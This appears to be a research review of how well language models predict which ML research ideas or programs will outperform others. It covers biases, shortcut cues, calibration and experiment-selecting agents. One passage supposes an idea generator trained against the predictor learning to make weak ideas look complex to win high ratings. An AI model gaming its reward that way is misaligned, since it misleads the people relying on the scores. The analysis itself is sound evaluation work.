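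Mule and colleagues report a statistically significant recency bias for four of the five models. Their test compares accuracy on pairs where the newer idea won with accuracy on all other pairs, including pairs of ideas from the same year, which exaggerates the bias of some models. They report a bias of 10.7 points for the model trained with Dr. GRPO, but its accuracy was only 3.1 points higher where the newer idea won than where the older one won. Most of the 10.7 points comes from its poor results on same-year pairs. The model trained on GPT-5's explanations did better where the older idea won, yet the same calculation gives it a bias of 6 points towards newer ideas.

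The bias looks largest on the "easy" pairs, those with the biggest gap in scores. The label-trained model got 89% right where the newer idea won and 58% where the older one did. But the newer idea won 73 of these 91 pairs and the older one only 12, so the 58% represents seven correct predictions. Mule and colleagues' error range for the bias on these pairs runs from almost nothing to 46 points, so the overall figures are much better evidence.

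The longer description belonged to the winning idea in 52% of the training pairs, so length was nearly useless as a shortcut. The label-trained model showed no significant preference for longer descriptions. The model trained by reinforcement alone did 12 points better when the longer idea won than when the shorter one did, and the difference grew to 20 points on the pairs with the smallest gap in scores. Mule and colleagues suspect that rewarding only the final answer reinforces such biases. It is also possible that the untrained model already favored longer texts, as language models often do, and that training directly on labels was better at removing this bias. Testing the untrained model for length bias would help to distinguish these explanations.

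Mule and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro reword the winning idea in each pair while keeping every technical detail. No model's accuracy changed significantly, and the largest change was a gain of 3.3 points. They conclude that the models respond to an idea's meaning rather than its phrasing. The test supports a narrower conclusion, because a reworded description still contains the same equations, components and hints about the idea's age. Average accuracy can also stay the same when individual answers flip in opposite directions. And because Gemini reworded only the winner, a model that favored Gemini's style would have gained accuracy.

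Explanations help little in finding these biases. The Dr. GRPO model sometimes described an idea as "more recent" without seeing any dates, yet its accuracy was almost the same whichever idea was newer. The label-trained model relies on age much more and gives no explanations. In Marioriyad and colleagues' experiment, the labels changed many answers, but none of the explanations mentioned them. A cue mentioned in an explanation is a reason to run a stress test, but the test is worth running even if no cue is mentioned.

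### When a cue is good evidence

Mule and colleagues argue that recency isn't a bias their models need to overcome. Good forecasters start from base rates, and newer methods do tend to beat older ones on language benchmarks, so a forecaster who knows nothing else should bet on the newer method. Mule and colleagues are right that ignoring this would lower accuracy on their test.

Baig and colleagues had models rate which of two safety proposals was more novel. For the five models they examined, these ratings had a correlation of between 0.36 and 0.51 with researchers' preferences, but almost none with the models' own choices. The models could recognise novelty but did not use it when choosing. Their choices instead followed their ratings of importance, which were only weakly related to what the researchers preferred. The researchers' preferences are opinions rather than results, but a model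 predicting results could also ignore a useful cue and rely on a weak one.

The trouble with a base rate is that it belongs to a particular set of pairs. In odds form,

$$\text{odds that the newer idea wins} = \text{base-rate odds} \times \text{odds from the descriptions}.$$

Suppose a careful reading of two descriptions favours the older method by 2 to 1. Among published pairs, the newer method wins about three times as often as the older one, so the combined odds are $3 \times \tfrac{1}{2}$, or 3 to 2 for the newer method. Now suppose the newer idea is untested and comes from a lab where only 20% of new ideas beat the baseline. The odds that the newer idea wins are then 1 to 4 before the reading and 1 to 8 after it, so a predictor should choose the older method. A predictor that has learned the published base rate will wrongly choose the newer one. If both ideas are new, age doesn't help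 predict which will win.

A cue can also stop working once people write proposals to exploit it. A language model can add equations to a proposal in seconds without improving the method. Wen and colleagues suggest using their system as a reward model, which means training an idea generator to produce whatever the system rates highly. The generator would probably learn to produce complex, specialised ideas. On the flagged cues, the system was wrong on nearly 39% of the unsupported pairs, against 18% of the supported ones. If a generator made all its bad ideas look complex, the error rate would move towards 39%, or past it, since the unsupported pairs include neutral ones, where the cue favours neither idea.

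Tests of novelty judging already show something similar. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) had GPT-5.5 write five research questions for each case and kept the one with the highest novelty score. Language-model judges preferred these questions to the ones the papers' authors asked, while human experts preferred the authors' questions and often described the model's as narrow. Picking the best of five selects for high scores much more weakly than training a generator on thousands of scores would.

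A judge that sees only the text may base much of its verdict on how novel an idea sounds, and checking claims against the literature may reduce this. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) compared 26 pairs, each made up of the version of an idea that its authors went on to write and a quick rewrite of the same starting point. A text-only judge rated the authors' version more novel in 19 pairs and the rewrite more novel in three. A judge that looked up earlier work for each claim of novelty split 13 to 9. These results are a hint at most, because only four of the pairs that both judges decided changed sides.

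Language models sometimes rate their own writing more highly, which would be a problem for a research agent that both proposes and selects ideas. Bansal and colleagues found little sign of this bias in forecasts. They compared each model's forecasts for its own ideas with other models' forecasts for the same ideas, after adjusting for each model's general optimism. The difference averaged 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.07. But nobody had selected the ideas for high forecasts or trained the models to produce ideas that get them, so the result doesn't cover a generator that has learned to produce ideas its judge rates highly.

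### Many weak cues at once

Both groups test one cue at a time, and a predictor that combines many weak cues can pass every such test. Imagine 25 unrelated cues, each of which points to the winner in 57% of pairs, and a predictor that counts them and picks the idea with more in its favour. If $X$ is the number of the other 24 cues that point to the winner, the predictor is right when $X \geq 12$ if the cue being tested favours the winner, and when $X \geq 13$ if it favours the loser. This gives

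$$P(X \geq 12) \approx 82\%, \qquad P(X \geq 13) \approx 69\%,$$

and an overall accuracy of about 76%.

Wen and colleagues' system averages 81.3% and 68.5%, with 77% overall. A predictor that understood nothing about the methods could therefore produce almost exactly the same results, and all 25 cues would pass their threshold. This doesn't show that the system works that way. Real cues overlap, so 25 unrelated ones would be hard to find, and a predictor with sound judgement and a few mild biases could produce the same figures. But the stress tests can't distinguish between these two kinds of predictor.

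Wen and colleagues acknowledge in the body of their paper that they can't rule out that the system exploits superficial features. This is more accurate than their abstract, which says they verified that the system "does not exploit superficial features".

Counting 25 weak cues may resemble what an experienced researcher does, since much of research intuition may be a collection of loose associations. Whether a predictor relies on such cues makes no practical difference on published pairs, but it matters when the predictor is applied to ideas for which those associations no longer hold.

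### Controls a careful evaluator would add

The most useful addition would be a classifier trained only on the cues. An evaluator would describe each pair of ideas by the differences in a few numbers, such as age, length, number of equations and rated complexity, and train a simple model on the same outcome labels. If this model scored 75% on the test pairs, the full predictor's 77% would be little improvement, whereas a score of 60% would mean that the predictor uses something other than these cues. Unlike a stress test, this would also detect the effect of combinations of cues. The language model that rates complexity should compare the ideas in both orders, without being told which one won, so that a bias toward answering yes doesn't leak the label.

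The evaluator should then report the predictor's accuracy on the pairs that the cue-only classifier gets wrong, and on the pairs where the classifier's prediction is close to 50–50. Accuracy on the second group is probably the better estimate of how well the predictor would compare two new ideas that superficial cues don't distinguish.

The system's accuracy on conference pairs should also be compared with that of a rule that always picks the paper's own method. This rule could be very accurate, since authors seldom publish a method that loses to its baselines, but Wen and colleagues don't report its score. Reporting the system's accuracy separately for pairs of two baselines would help, since the authors had no stake in which of those won. A score of 77% there as well would be strong evidence that the system can do more than recognise the paper's own method.

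A language model could remove many cues at once by rewriting every description in the same template, at the same length and with the same amount of mathematics. Mule and colleagues ask for equations in the descriptions wherever the paper has them, so a mathematical paper yields a mathematical description. Rewriting can also remove useful information, because some details that reveal a method's age also affect how well it works. Replacing the name of a 2019 language model with "a pretrained model" hides both the date and how good the model was. A fall in accuracy after rewriting would therefore be an upper limit on how much the predictor relied on style.

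Evaluators can also remove an idea's substance and keep its style, which should lower accuracy if the forecasts depend on the substance. Bansal and colleagues tried a version of this by withholding the code for each proposed change and leaving only the written idea. The three strongest models' forecasts got worse, though most of the differences were within the margin of error. Baig and colleagues instead removed a distraction, the research question that the proposals answered. Five models' accuracy rose by an average of 17 points on pairs that answered the same question and didn't change on average on pairs that answered different questions. Only 18 pairs shared a question, but any evaluator could easily hide a suspected cue.

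Developers can reduce the predictor's reliance on age by choosing training pairs so that the newer method wins half of them. They would have to keep this balance throughout training, since in the image-classifier experiments, a little fine-tuning on data with a strong shortcut could quickly undo the benefit of earlier, cleaner training. Users can then account for the base rate by multiplying the predictor's odds by prior odds that suit their situation, such as 3 to 1 for the newer method in a published comparison, or 1 to 4 for an untested idea in a lab where most ideas fail.

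## Predictions about ideas that were never published

Published comparisons are imperfect test questions because the predictor may have read the result and because authors choose which results to publish. Unpublished ideas avoid the first problem, since no training text contains their scores. They also avoid the second if somebody tests every idea in the set and reports the failures too, because a predictor then gains nothing from knowing which results authors like to publish.

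Few groups have tested predictions about unpublished ideas, because someone has to pay for the runs. Wen and colleagues used experiments that researchers had already run for another study. Two later groups used programs written by language models, which are much cheaper to run.

### Thirty-three prompting ideas

Wen and colleagues started with 35 ideas for new prompting methods, half from a language model and half from researchers in language processing. Other researchers had implemented them, almost certainly as part of the execution study by Si and colleagues. Wen and colleagues paired each new method with its baseline, used the measured results to determine which performed better, and dropped the ties, which left 33 pairs. Their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 system correctly predicted the winner in 21 of the 33 (63.6%).

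The 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%. Random guessing would get 21 or more of the 33 pairs right about 8% of the time. A system with a true accuracy of 77%, this system's score on published pairs, would get 21 or fewer right about 6% of the time. So the result is weak evidence that the system beats chance on unpublished ideas, and about equally weak evidence that it does worse on them than on published ones. The abstract presents the 63.6% as a sign that the system could guide the training of idea generators, but 33 pairs are weak support for that claim.

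The main strength of this test is how its projects were selected. Si and colleagues let each researcher choose topics but assigned the idea at random, and nobody withdrew a project because of bad results. Of the 23 people who didn't finish, one had an idea too vague to build and the rest stopped for personal reasons.

The descriptions still contain some hindsight, however, because Wen and colleagues took them from papers that the researchers wrote after running the experiments. The execution study barred changes to the core method, but researchers could settle the details, and they recorded 20 changes to prompt details across the 43 projects. The system therefore received a somewhat more finished version of each idea than existed before the work began.

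### Would always choosing the baseline have done as well?

Each of the 33 pairs compares a new method with a baseline, so a predictor could ignore the ideas and always pick the new method, or always pick the baseline. The system's 21 correct predictions beat both strategies only if the baseline won 13 to 20 of the pairs. Wen and colleagues don't report how many the baseline won.

Reviewers in the execution study scored each finished project's effectiveness from 1 to 10, where 3 meant mostly on par with existing baselines, 5 meant mixed results with small gains, and 6 meant noticeable improvements on some datasets. The AI ideas averaged 4.1 and the human ones 4.8, so the typical new method fell roughly between matching its baseline and occasionally beating it. One reviewer gave an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" a low score because it hardly improved on simply prompting the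 model to be empathetic.

These averages don't determine a win rate, because a method that is on par with its baseline can still narrowly win two benchmarks out of three and be labeled the winner. But it is quite possible that the baseline won 21 or more of the 33 pairs. If so, always predicting that the baseline would win would have been at least as accurate as the system.

The 63.6% accuracy could also understate the system's skill. The system was trained on published pairs, where new methods usually win. If most of the new methods lost here, it got 21 pairs right despite training that favored predicting a win for the new method. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs where the new method won and pairs where it lost would settle the question. The score of off-the-shelf GPT-4.1 on the same pairs would also help.

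Experts had little success predicting how well ideas of this kind would work. In the execution study, the correlation between effectiveness ratings before and after execution was 0.17 for the AI ideas and 0.02 for the human ones. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to picking the more effective of two ideas about 55% of the time. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 63.6%, because the reviewers rated ideas on a scale rather than choosing between a method and its baseline.

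Si and colleagues have since released all their data, and several of the researchers turned their projects into paper submissions, so the data used to train a model in 2026 may include the results. Repeating this test with each new generation of models therefore requires a new set of unpublished ideas.

### Programs written by research agents

Zheng and colleagues got a far larger set by collecting programs from two research agents, AIDE and AutoMind. The agents wrote 1,329 working programs for 26 competition tasks, such as grading essays, telling icebergs from ships in radar images and predicting taxi fares. Zheng and colleagues removed duplicates and limited how often any one method appeared, which left 895 programs. They then paired the programs within each task and dropped pairs without a clear winner, leaving 18,438.

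An agent had just written the programs, so a predictor can't have memorised their scores. But the tasks all come from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, and people have discussed many of these competitions in public for years. The predictor may well have learned from those discussions which kind of model wins on a given dataset. That knowledge is useful to anyone entering the competition, but it makes the test less informative about problems nobody has worked on.

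For each pair, the predictor receives the task description, a report on the dataset, and both programs. It picks a winner and gives its confidence. Guessing scores 50%, because the winner comes first in about half of the pairs and the predictor doesn't have to give the same answer when the order is reversed. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, scored 61.5% in its reasoning mode, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 58.8%. Neither had any training on the task.

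These scores are less precise than they look, because one program can appear in as many as 49 pairs. Zheng and colleagues report a spread of 0.2 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, but that reflects only three repeats on the same pairs. The variation between tasks is a better guide to the scores' precision. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored below 50% on 7 of the 26 tasks, and among the 22 tasks with more than 20 pairs, its accuracy ranged from 39% on a table of forest data to 76% on matching patent phrases.

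Weighting those 22 tasks equally gives an average of about 60%, with a margin of error of about five points, which is clearly better than guessing. The lead over GPT-5.1 is much less certain, because each model was ahead on 11 of the 22 tasks.

### What the predictor needed to see

Zheng and colleagues checked where the accuracy came from by changing what the predictor could read.

| Information used | Accuracy |
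|---|---|
| Complexity ratings only, always picking the more complex program | 50.8% |
| Task description and code | 56.7% |
| The same, with an irrelevant data description | 56.8% |
| The same, with correct statistics about the data | 59.0% |
| The same, with a correct verbal report on the data | 61.3% |

For the first row, a language model rated the complexity of each program's engineering, model architecture and data processing from 1 to 10, and the rule picked the program with the higher total. Complexity alone is almost useless for predicting the winner here, which is a stronger result than any available for the published pairs. It doesn't rule out other shortcuts, such as always favouring one family of models on text and another on tables.

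To make the data reports, GPT-5.1 wrote a script that measured the dataset, a person checked that the script had run without errors, and GPT-5.1 turned the output into prose. For instance, if only 8.5% of the examples were positive, the report would include a warning that plain accuracy was a poor metric.

The irrelevant description is a good control because longer prompts sometimes change a model's answers regardless of content. Here, extra text helped only when it described the right data. In one of the printed cases, the report described a dataset of about 5,500 examples, and the predictor correctly chose a set of decision trees over a complicated neural network that was likely to overfit.

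Code and the task description alone raised accuracy from 50% to 56.7%, more than half of the total gain over guessing, so Zheng and colleagues give the data reports too much credit when they conclude that the predictions succeed because the model understands the data. The verbal reports also contain more than facts about data. GPT-5.1 was prompted to discuss the advantages and risks of different architectures, though not to recommend one, and the report on patent phrases includes a comment that large sequence models may be wasted on such short inputs. Some of the 2.3-point difference in accuracy between the statistics and the verbal reports may therefore come from GPT-5.1's assessments of the methods. Removing those passages from the reports would be an easy way to check.

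Telling an agent's early drafts from its later improvements, another possible shortcut, doesn't seem to help, because DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 60.4% on pairs from the same agent run and 61.7% on pairs from different runs. It also did nearly as well when both programs used the same algorithm (60.7%) as when they used different ones (62.8%). Reasoning made a larger difference. On a smaller set of 2,292 pairs, accuracy fell from 61.3% to 55.9% when the model had to answer without reasoning first. Among Alibaba's Qwen models, accuracy improved little beyond 30 billion parameters.

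Running the programs doesn't give a perfect answer either. A program usually estimates its own quality on a portion of the training data that it holds back, while the competition scores it on hidden test data. Picking the program with the better estimate finds the real winner in 72.2% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy is therefore about halfway between that of a coin toss and that of running both programs, and its prediction takes only a few seconds of computing time. Zheng and colleagues treat 72.2% as a ceiling on prediction, but a predictor that recognised overfitting in the code could exceed it by being right about some of the pairs where the programs' own estimates are wrong.

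### Picking the best of five

Choosing from a longer list was much harder. The predictor put the best program first in 43.4% of lists of three, 35.0% of lists of four and 31.1% of lists of five. Random guessing would be right 33%, 25% and 20% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues attribute this fall to a failure to judge programs globally rather than in pairs. But the correlation between the predicted and real orders stayed between 0.22 and 0.25 whatever the length of the list. It should have dropped too if the predictor had become worse at telling programs apart. If real and predicted quality both followed bell curves, with just enough correlation to give 61.3% accuracy on pairs, the predictor would find the best of five about a third of the time, slightly more often than it did. So most of the fall comes from having more wrong answers to choose from, and only a little from the model handling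 lists badly.

A predictor that is 61% accurate on pairs will usually fail to pick the best of five candidates, so it is of limited help to a lab with the budget to test only one. Zheng and colleagues also built their predictor into an agent, ForeAgent, which uses it to choose what to run.

### Forecasting the score itself

Bansal and colleagues asked models to predict a working program's new score after a change, rather than to pick a winner. Seven of their eight competitions also appear in Zheng and colleagues' set.

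The starting point for each competition was a program from the middle of the leaderboard. A language model proposed four changes to it, implemented each one and ran the result, then proposed two further changes to each of the four new programs. This gave 12 ideas per model for each competition, or 288 across three models and eight competitions. In one text task, Fable 5.1 suggested training a second model and averaging its predictions with the first one's, which reduced log loss, an error measure where lower is better, from 0.432 to 0.361.

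In half of the prompts, Bansal and colleagues told the model to propose an idea that would make the score worse. The idea had to be one a competent researcher might suggest in good faith, without sabotage or any hint of the expected direction. These prompts ensured that the set contained plenty of failures, but they also made it unrepresentative of the ideas a lab would normally consider. Bansal and colleagues excluded 19 ideas because the run failed or a model gave no usable forecast, and analysed the remaining 269.

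A change of 0.01 can be large in one competition and trivial in another, so they divided every change by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of all the real changes in that competition, and flipped signs where needed so that positive always means better. Five models at their highest reasoning setting saw the task, the program and its score, the proposed idea and the code edit, and then made forecasts. The last column of the table can be calculated from the $R^2$ and the slope.

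| Model | $R^2$ | Slope | Right direction | Average real change when the forecast is $+1\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | $+0.80\sigma$ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | $+0.72\sigma$ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | $+0.68\sigma$ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | $+0.72\sigma$ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | $+0.62\sigma$ |

An $R^2$ of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, is a correlation of 0.70. Bansal and colleagues also calculate that, if forecasts and results follow bell curves, the idea a model ranks first achieves on average a fraction $\sqrt{R^2}$ of the best idea's gain, with both gains measured from the average idea. In a batch of ten, the best idea would be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, the one Opus 5.5 ranks first about 1.1, and the one Kimi K3 ranks first only about 0.55.

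In the real results, most changes had very little effect, with many within a quarter of $\sigma$ of zero, and a few had a large effect, so the distribution was not a bell curve. Because $R^2$ is calculated from squared distances, those few count heavily. A model that predicts the occasional huge gain but predicts everything else only roughly can get a good $R^2$. Such a model may be just what a lab wants, but it won't help much in ranking twenty small tweaks.

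Only about 43% of the ideas improved the score, so always forecasting a fall would get the direction right about 57% of the time, compared with the 82% above. The prompt told the proposing models which way to push the score, and the score moved that way about 74% of the time. Opus 5.5 forecast the direction more accurately than that without being told what the prompt had asked for, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were less accurate.

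### Do the models underestimate large changes?

The slope comes from plotting each model's forecasts against the real changes. Opus 5.5's slope of 0.61 means that it forecast an average gain of about $1.2\sigma$ for ideas that gained $2\sigma$. Bansal and colleagues report that all five models systematically underestimate the size of changes. In the leaf classification task, for example, one change to the training loss lowered the score by $1.16\sigma$, while Opus 5.5 forecast a fall of $0.31\sigma$.

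The description is accurate, but a slope below 1 isn't a fault. Any honest forecaster with imperfect information has one. Let $F$ be the forecast change and $Y$ the real one. The two statistics are

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(F,Y)}{\operatorname{var}(Y)}, \qquad R^2 = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(F,Y)^2}{\operatorname{var}(F)\,\operatorname{var}(Y)}.$$

A forecaster is well calibrated if the ideas it expects to gain $1\sigma$ do gain $1\sigma$ on average, and likewise for every other forecast. Then $\operatorname{cov}(F,Y) = \operatorname{var}(F)$, and both formulas reduce to $\operatorname{var}(F)/\operatorname{var}(Y)$, so the forecaster's slope equals its $R^2$. The slope is below 1 because nobody can foresee all the reasons the biggest successes did so well.

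If Opus 5.5 were well calibrated, its slope would equal its $R^2$ of 0.49, but the slope is 0.61, so its forecasts are too large for their accuracy. The same is true of the other four models, whose slopes are all higher than their $R^2$. The last column of the table divides $R^2$ by the slope to give the average real gain when a model forecasts a gain of $1\sigma$, which is about $0.8\sigma$ for Opus 5.5. Scaling the forecasts up in response to the finding would therefore make them worse. Shrinking them by a fifth for Opus 5.5, and by about a third for GPT-6 Astra, would improve their calibration.

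### Easy tasks, hard tasks and one bad miss

Results varied widely between tasks, which the pooled figures don't show. Opus 5.5's $R^2$ was 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's was 0.81 on a task with tabular data and 0.02 on leaf classification. Each task had at most 36 ideas, so one or two large changes can greatly raise or lower its $R^2$.

The two studies suggest that a competition's difficulty depends on what the model has to predict. Removing stains and creases from scanned documents was the second-hardest task for Opus 5.5, which predicted the effect of one edit with an $R^2$ of 0.43. The same competition was among the easiest of Zheng and colleagues' larger tasks for DeepSeek-V3.2, which had to choose the better of two quite different programs and was right in 76% of 974 pairs.

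The clearest failed forecast among the examples that Bansal and colleagues print also came from the dog-breed task. The program classified photographs into 120 breeds. It first fitted a simple classifier to 2,048 features from a pretrained network, then used the result as the starting point for training a neural network further. Asked for a change that would lower the score, GPT-6 Astra proposed making the simple classifier's penalty on large weights ten times stronger. Opus 5.5 forecast that the score would fall by $1.29\sigma$, but it rose by $1.00\sigma$.

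Both models seem to have made the same mistake. A penalty that strong would probably make the simple classifier too cautious if the program used its answers directly. Here the classifier only set the starting point for later training, which could correct any excess caution. The competition also scores entries by log loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily, so a more cautious start may have helped. This explanation is a guess made after the fact, when explanations are easy to find. Still, the example shows that a correct general rule can produce a forecast with the wrong sign when applied to a particular program.

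One of the successes is less impressive than it looks. In a competition to predict which requests for free pizza on Reddit would succeed, Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that records whether the giver's username was known. Opus 5.5 forecast that this would raise the score by $2.96\sigma$, and the score rose by $2.75\sigma$. But a request normally has a known giver only if somebody gave a pizza, so the column leaks the answer. Opus 5.5 may have worked this out from the column's name or read about it, since the competition is old and public. Kimi K3 missed the leak and forecast a fall in the score.

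Information about the data helped less here than in Zheng and colleagues' study. Adding a description of the dataset and its first 20 rows improved only Opus 5.5's forecasts. The current score may already give the models much of the information that a data report would add.

### One run per idea

Three of the forecasting models had also written the ideas, but Bansal and colleagues found a self-preference of at most $0.03\sigma$, which is too small to affect any of the results above.

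Training noise is a bigger worry, because Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once. If noise made up a fifth of the variance in the results, even a perfect forecaster would get an $R^2$ of only 0.80, and Opus 5.5's 0.49 would be about 60% of what was achievable. If noise also raised the earlier program's score, every follow-up to it will look worse than it is. Many of the small changes may have the wrong sign for this reason, and every model's accuracy on direction was higher without the changes smaller than $0.25\sigma$.

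### Why the percentages don't share a scale

The three studies put different questions to different models:

| | Prompting ideas | Agents' programs | Changes to a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with retrieval | Two off-the-shelf models | Five newer off-the-shelf models |
| What it saw | Two written ideas and summaries of related papers | Two programs and a data report | One program with its score, an idea and the code edit |
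| Question | Which wins on more benchmarks? | Which scores higher? | What will the new score be? |
| Scoring | Right in both orders | Right in one order | $R^2$, slope and direction |
| Test items | 33 | 18,438 | 269 |
| Best result | 63.6% | 61.5% | $R^2$ of 0.49, 82% for direction |

The 63.6% and the 61.5% are not directly comparable, because the first is a strict accuracy, which counts a pair as correct only if the system answers correctly in both orders. If reversing the order changed its answer on a tenth of the pairs, its accuracy averaged over both orders would be about 69%. The 82% is even less comparable to either figure, because always giving the same answer would have scored 57%.

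It is possible to convert $R^2$ into accuracy on pairs. If forecasts and results follow bell curves with correlation $r$, the chance of picking the better of two random ideas is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

This gives about 75% for Opus 5.5 and 62% for Kimi K3. Kimi K3's score is close to DeepSeek-V3.2's on agents' programs, but that isn't enough to conclude that the two models are equally good.

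The conversion can't correct for which ideas went into each test, though. Asking for harmful ideas widened the range of outcomes, and a wide range is easier to forecast. If Opus 5.5's errors stayed the same size while the real spread of outcomes halved, its $R^2$ would fall from 0.49 to about 0.19 and its accuracy on pairs from 75% to about 65%. A lab's own shortlist would probably have a narrower range like this, because somebody has already removed the obviously bad ideas. Near-ties also make outcomes harder to forecast. Zheng and colleagues removed ambiguous pairs, and Foster and colleagues discarded near-ties from their test of ranking, but Bansal and colleagues kept every small change. Tests that ask for a score can also differ in what information they give the models. Jaffe and Sherburn, for example, let models see the earlier results from the same series of experiments.

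A fair comparison would test the same ideas in every format. Bansal and colleagues have released their ideas with the measured changes in score, so nobody would have to run the ideas again. An evaluator could ask one model to predict the new score, then ask it to choose between two changes to the same program, showing the pair in both orders, and then repeat the choice with only the written ideas. Comparing the three results would show how much of the gap between these studies comes from how the question is asked and how much from the models.

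## Using predictions to choose which experiments run

A lab usually has many ideas but only enough computing time to test a few. Under some assumptions, it can use a predictor's accuracy at picking the better of two ideas to estimate how good the ideas it selects will be.

### What an accuracy is worth

The earlier formula for turning a correlation into accuracy on pairs also works in reverse. Suppose that forecasts and real scores are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and the relationship between them is a straight line plus noise. Then a predictor with accuracy $a$ on random pairs has a correlation of

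$$r = \sin\!\left(\pi\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right).$$

If an idea's forecast is $F$ standard deviations above the average forecast, its real score is on average $rF$ standard deviations above the average score, where $r$ is the correlation between forecasts and real scores. The highest of ten forecasts is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the real score of the idea ranked first out of ten is on average $1.54r$ standard deviations above the mean.

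| Accuracy on random pairs | $r$ | Top of 5 | Top of 10 | Top of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61.5% | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 64.4% | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 0.87 | 1.15 | 1.88 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.51 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was 61.5% accurate on agents' programs. Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned system scored 64.4% on the 45 pairs that researchers also judged and 77% on the full test set. A long list of ideas can make up for a weak predictor. Picking from 100 ideas with a predictor that is 64.4% accurate gains about as much as picking from ten with one that is 77% accurate.

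These gains are relative to the average idea, which may be worse than the baseline. If only 20% of ideas beat the baseline, the baseline is 0.84 standard deviations better than the average idea. The top pick of ten at 64.4% accuracy would then have about a 43% chance of beating the baseline, up from 20%, but would still be worse than the baseline on average. At 77% accuracy, the top pick would beat the baseline about 65% of the time.

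The conversion assumes random pairs, but most test sets don't use them. Mule and colleagues, for example, dropped every pair less than 0.8 standard deviations apart. The same filter would raise the measured accuracy of the predictor that gets 64.4% of random pairs right to about 71%. Putting 71% into the formula would then give an expected gain of 0.95 standard deviations from a list of ten, instead of 0.67. Ties make the formula underestimate the gain. When two ideas are equally good, the label is random, which lowers the measured accuracy even though choosing either idea would give an equally good result.

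Wen and colleagues' scores are also strict accuracies, so they understate $r$. If the order of the two ideas changed the system's answer on a tenth of the 45 pairs, $r$ would be 0.57 rather than 0.44.

A correlation measured across many tasks can also overstate how well a model chooses among candidates for one task. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied a language model that scored chatbot answers to 5,000 prompts. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. The overall correlation was higher because some prompts get better answers from every chatbot. When the model chose one of four answers, it achieved 21% of the gain that perfect choices would have brought. It also gave tied scores in 67% of comparisons. When it had only two answers to choose from, asking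 it to compare them directly raised its share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%. The study didn't test research ideas, but a lab also chooses among candidates for one goal, so it should measure accuracy within such lists and have the model compare ideas rather than score them one by one.

### ForeAgent: ten candidates, one run

Zheng and colleagues built ForeAgent on top of AIDE, an agent that searches a tree of programs by writing a program, running it and then trying to improve it. ForeAgent changes the improvement step by proposing ten modified programs, comparing them in pairs using the task description, the data report and the code, and running only the highest-ranked one. A comparison counts only if the predictor outputs a confidence of at least 0.7, since this confidence tracked its accuracy in earlier tests. The measured result then goes back into the tree, so a bad prediction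 wastes one run but doesn't mislead the search for long.

ForeAgent and AIDE each attempted five scientific competitions, such as predicting how quickly mRNA vaccine molecules degrade. Both had 12 hours per competition and used the same model to write code. Averaged over three runs per competition, ForeAgent beat 6% more of the human contestants than AIDE did and reached its best performance in a sixth of the time. It also considered 3.2 times as many programs.

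The sixfold speed-up is larger than the predictor's accuracy would suggest. At 61.5% accuracy, the predictor's top pick of ten candidates should score 0.54 standard deviations above the average candidate, while the better of two random candidates should score 0.56 above it. One run chosen by the predictor should therefore replace about two random ones. The confidence threshold may help, and improvements can compound because each step starts from a better program. But with only five competitions and three runs each, the result could owe a lot to luck. The time a search takes to reach its peak is also noisy, since one lucky late run can change it by hours.

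### A knockout among fifteen

Foster and colleagues ran a larger test, with 20 tasks and ten runs of each. Their agent, AIRA-dojo, also searches a tree, and always builds on the program with the best score so far on validation data, which is held back from training. Normally it writes one modification and runs it. Foster and colleagues instead had it write 15 and run only the winner of a knockout tournament. A language model judges each match after reading both candidates' plans and programs, along with as many earlier programs and their scores as fit in its context.

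The judge, called a research preference model, is an off-the-shelf Qwen3.6-27B. The same model writes the programs, so any improvement comes from choosing which experiments to run rather than from a stronger model.

A second version runs pilot experiments before choosing a candidate. It has five minutes, on the same kind of chip the main agent uses, to test cut-down versions of the candidates, typically with less data, fewer training passes or a single validation split. It then writes up its findings, and a language model uses them to choose.

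| Method | Average score | Share of the gain from running all 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Run a random candidate | 0.684 | 0% |
| Knockout by reading | 0.711 | 42% |
| Knockout with pilot experiments | 0.729 | 70% |
| Run all 15, keep the best validation score | 0.748 | 100% |

A score of 0 is the worst that any agent achieved on a task, and 1 is the best published result. Every method had 24 hours, but the last row is a hypothetical ceiling because Foster and colleagues counted only the time spent on the candidate it kept. Choosing by the real test scores, which the agent never sees, would have reached 0.759, so even perfect choices would have added only 0.075. The rest of the agent's shortfall must have other causes, such as the quality of the candidates or always building on the current best.

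The shares in the last column roughly match those converted from accuracy. On 1,000 pairs from older runs, three frontier models that only read the candidates were right 65% to 67% of the time, which corresponds to 44% to 52% of the gain from perfect choices. Five-minute pilots raised accuracy to 78.5%, which corresponds to 78% of the gain. The match is partly luck, because the older pairs came from different tasks and excluded near-ties, and Foster and colleagues developed the method on those pairs with GPT-5 rather than Qwen.

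Both versions reached the unguided agent's final score in about 15 hours instead of 24. The version with pilots started slowly because the pilots use computing time, but it overtook the other late in the run. Longer pilots were more accurate, at 82.8% for 30 minutes and 84.0% for four hours, but they would have left the agent little time to run anything else.

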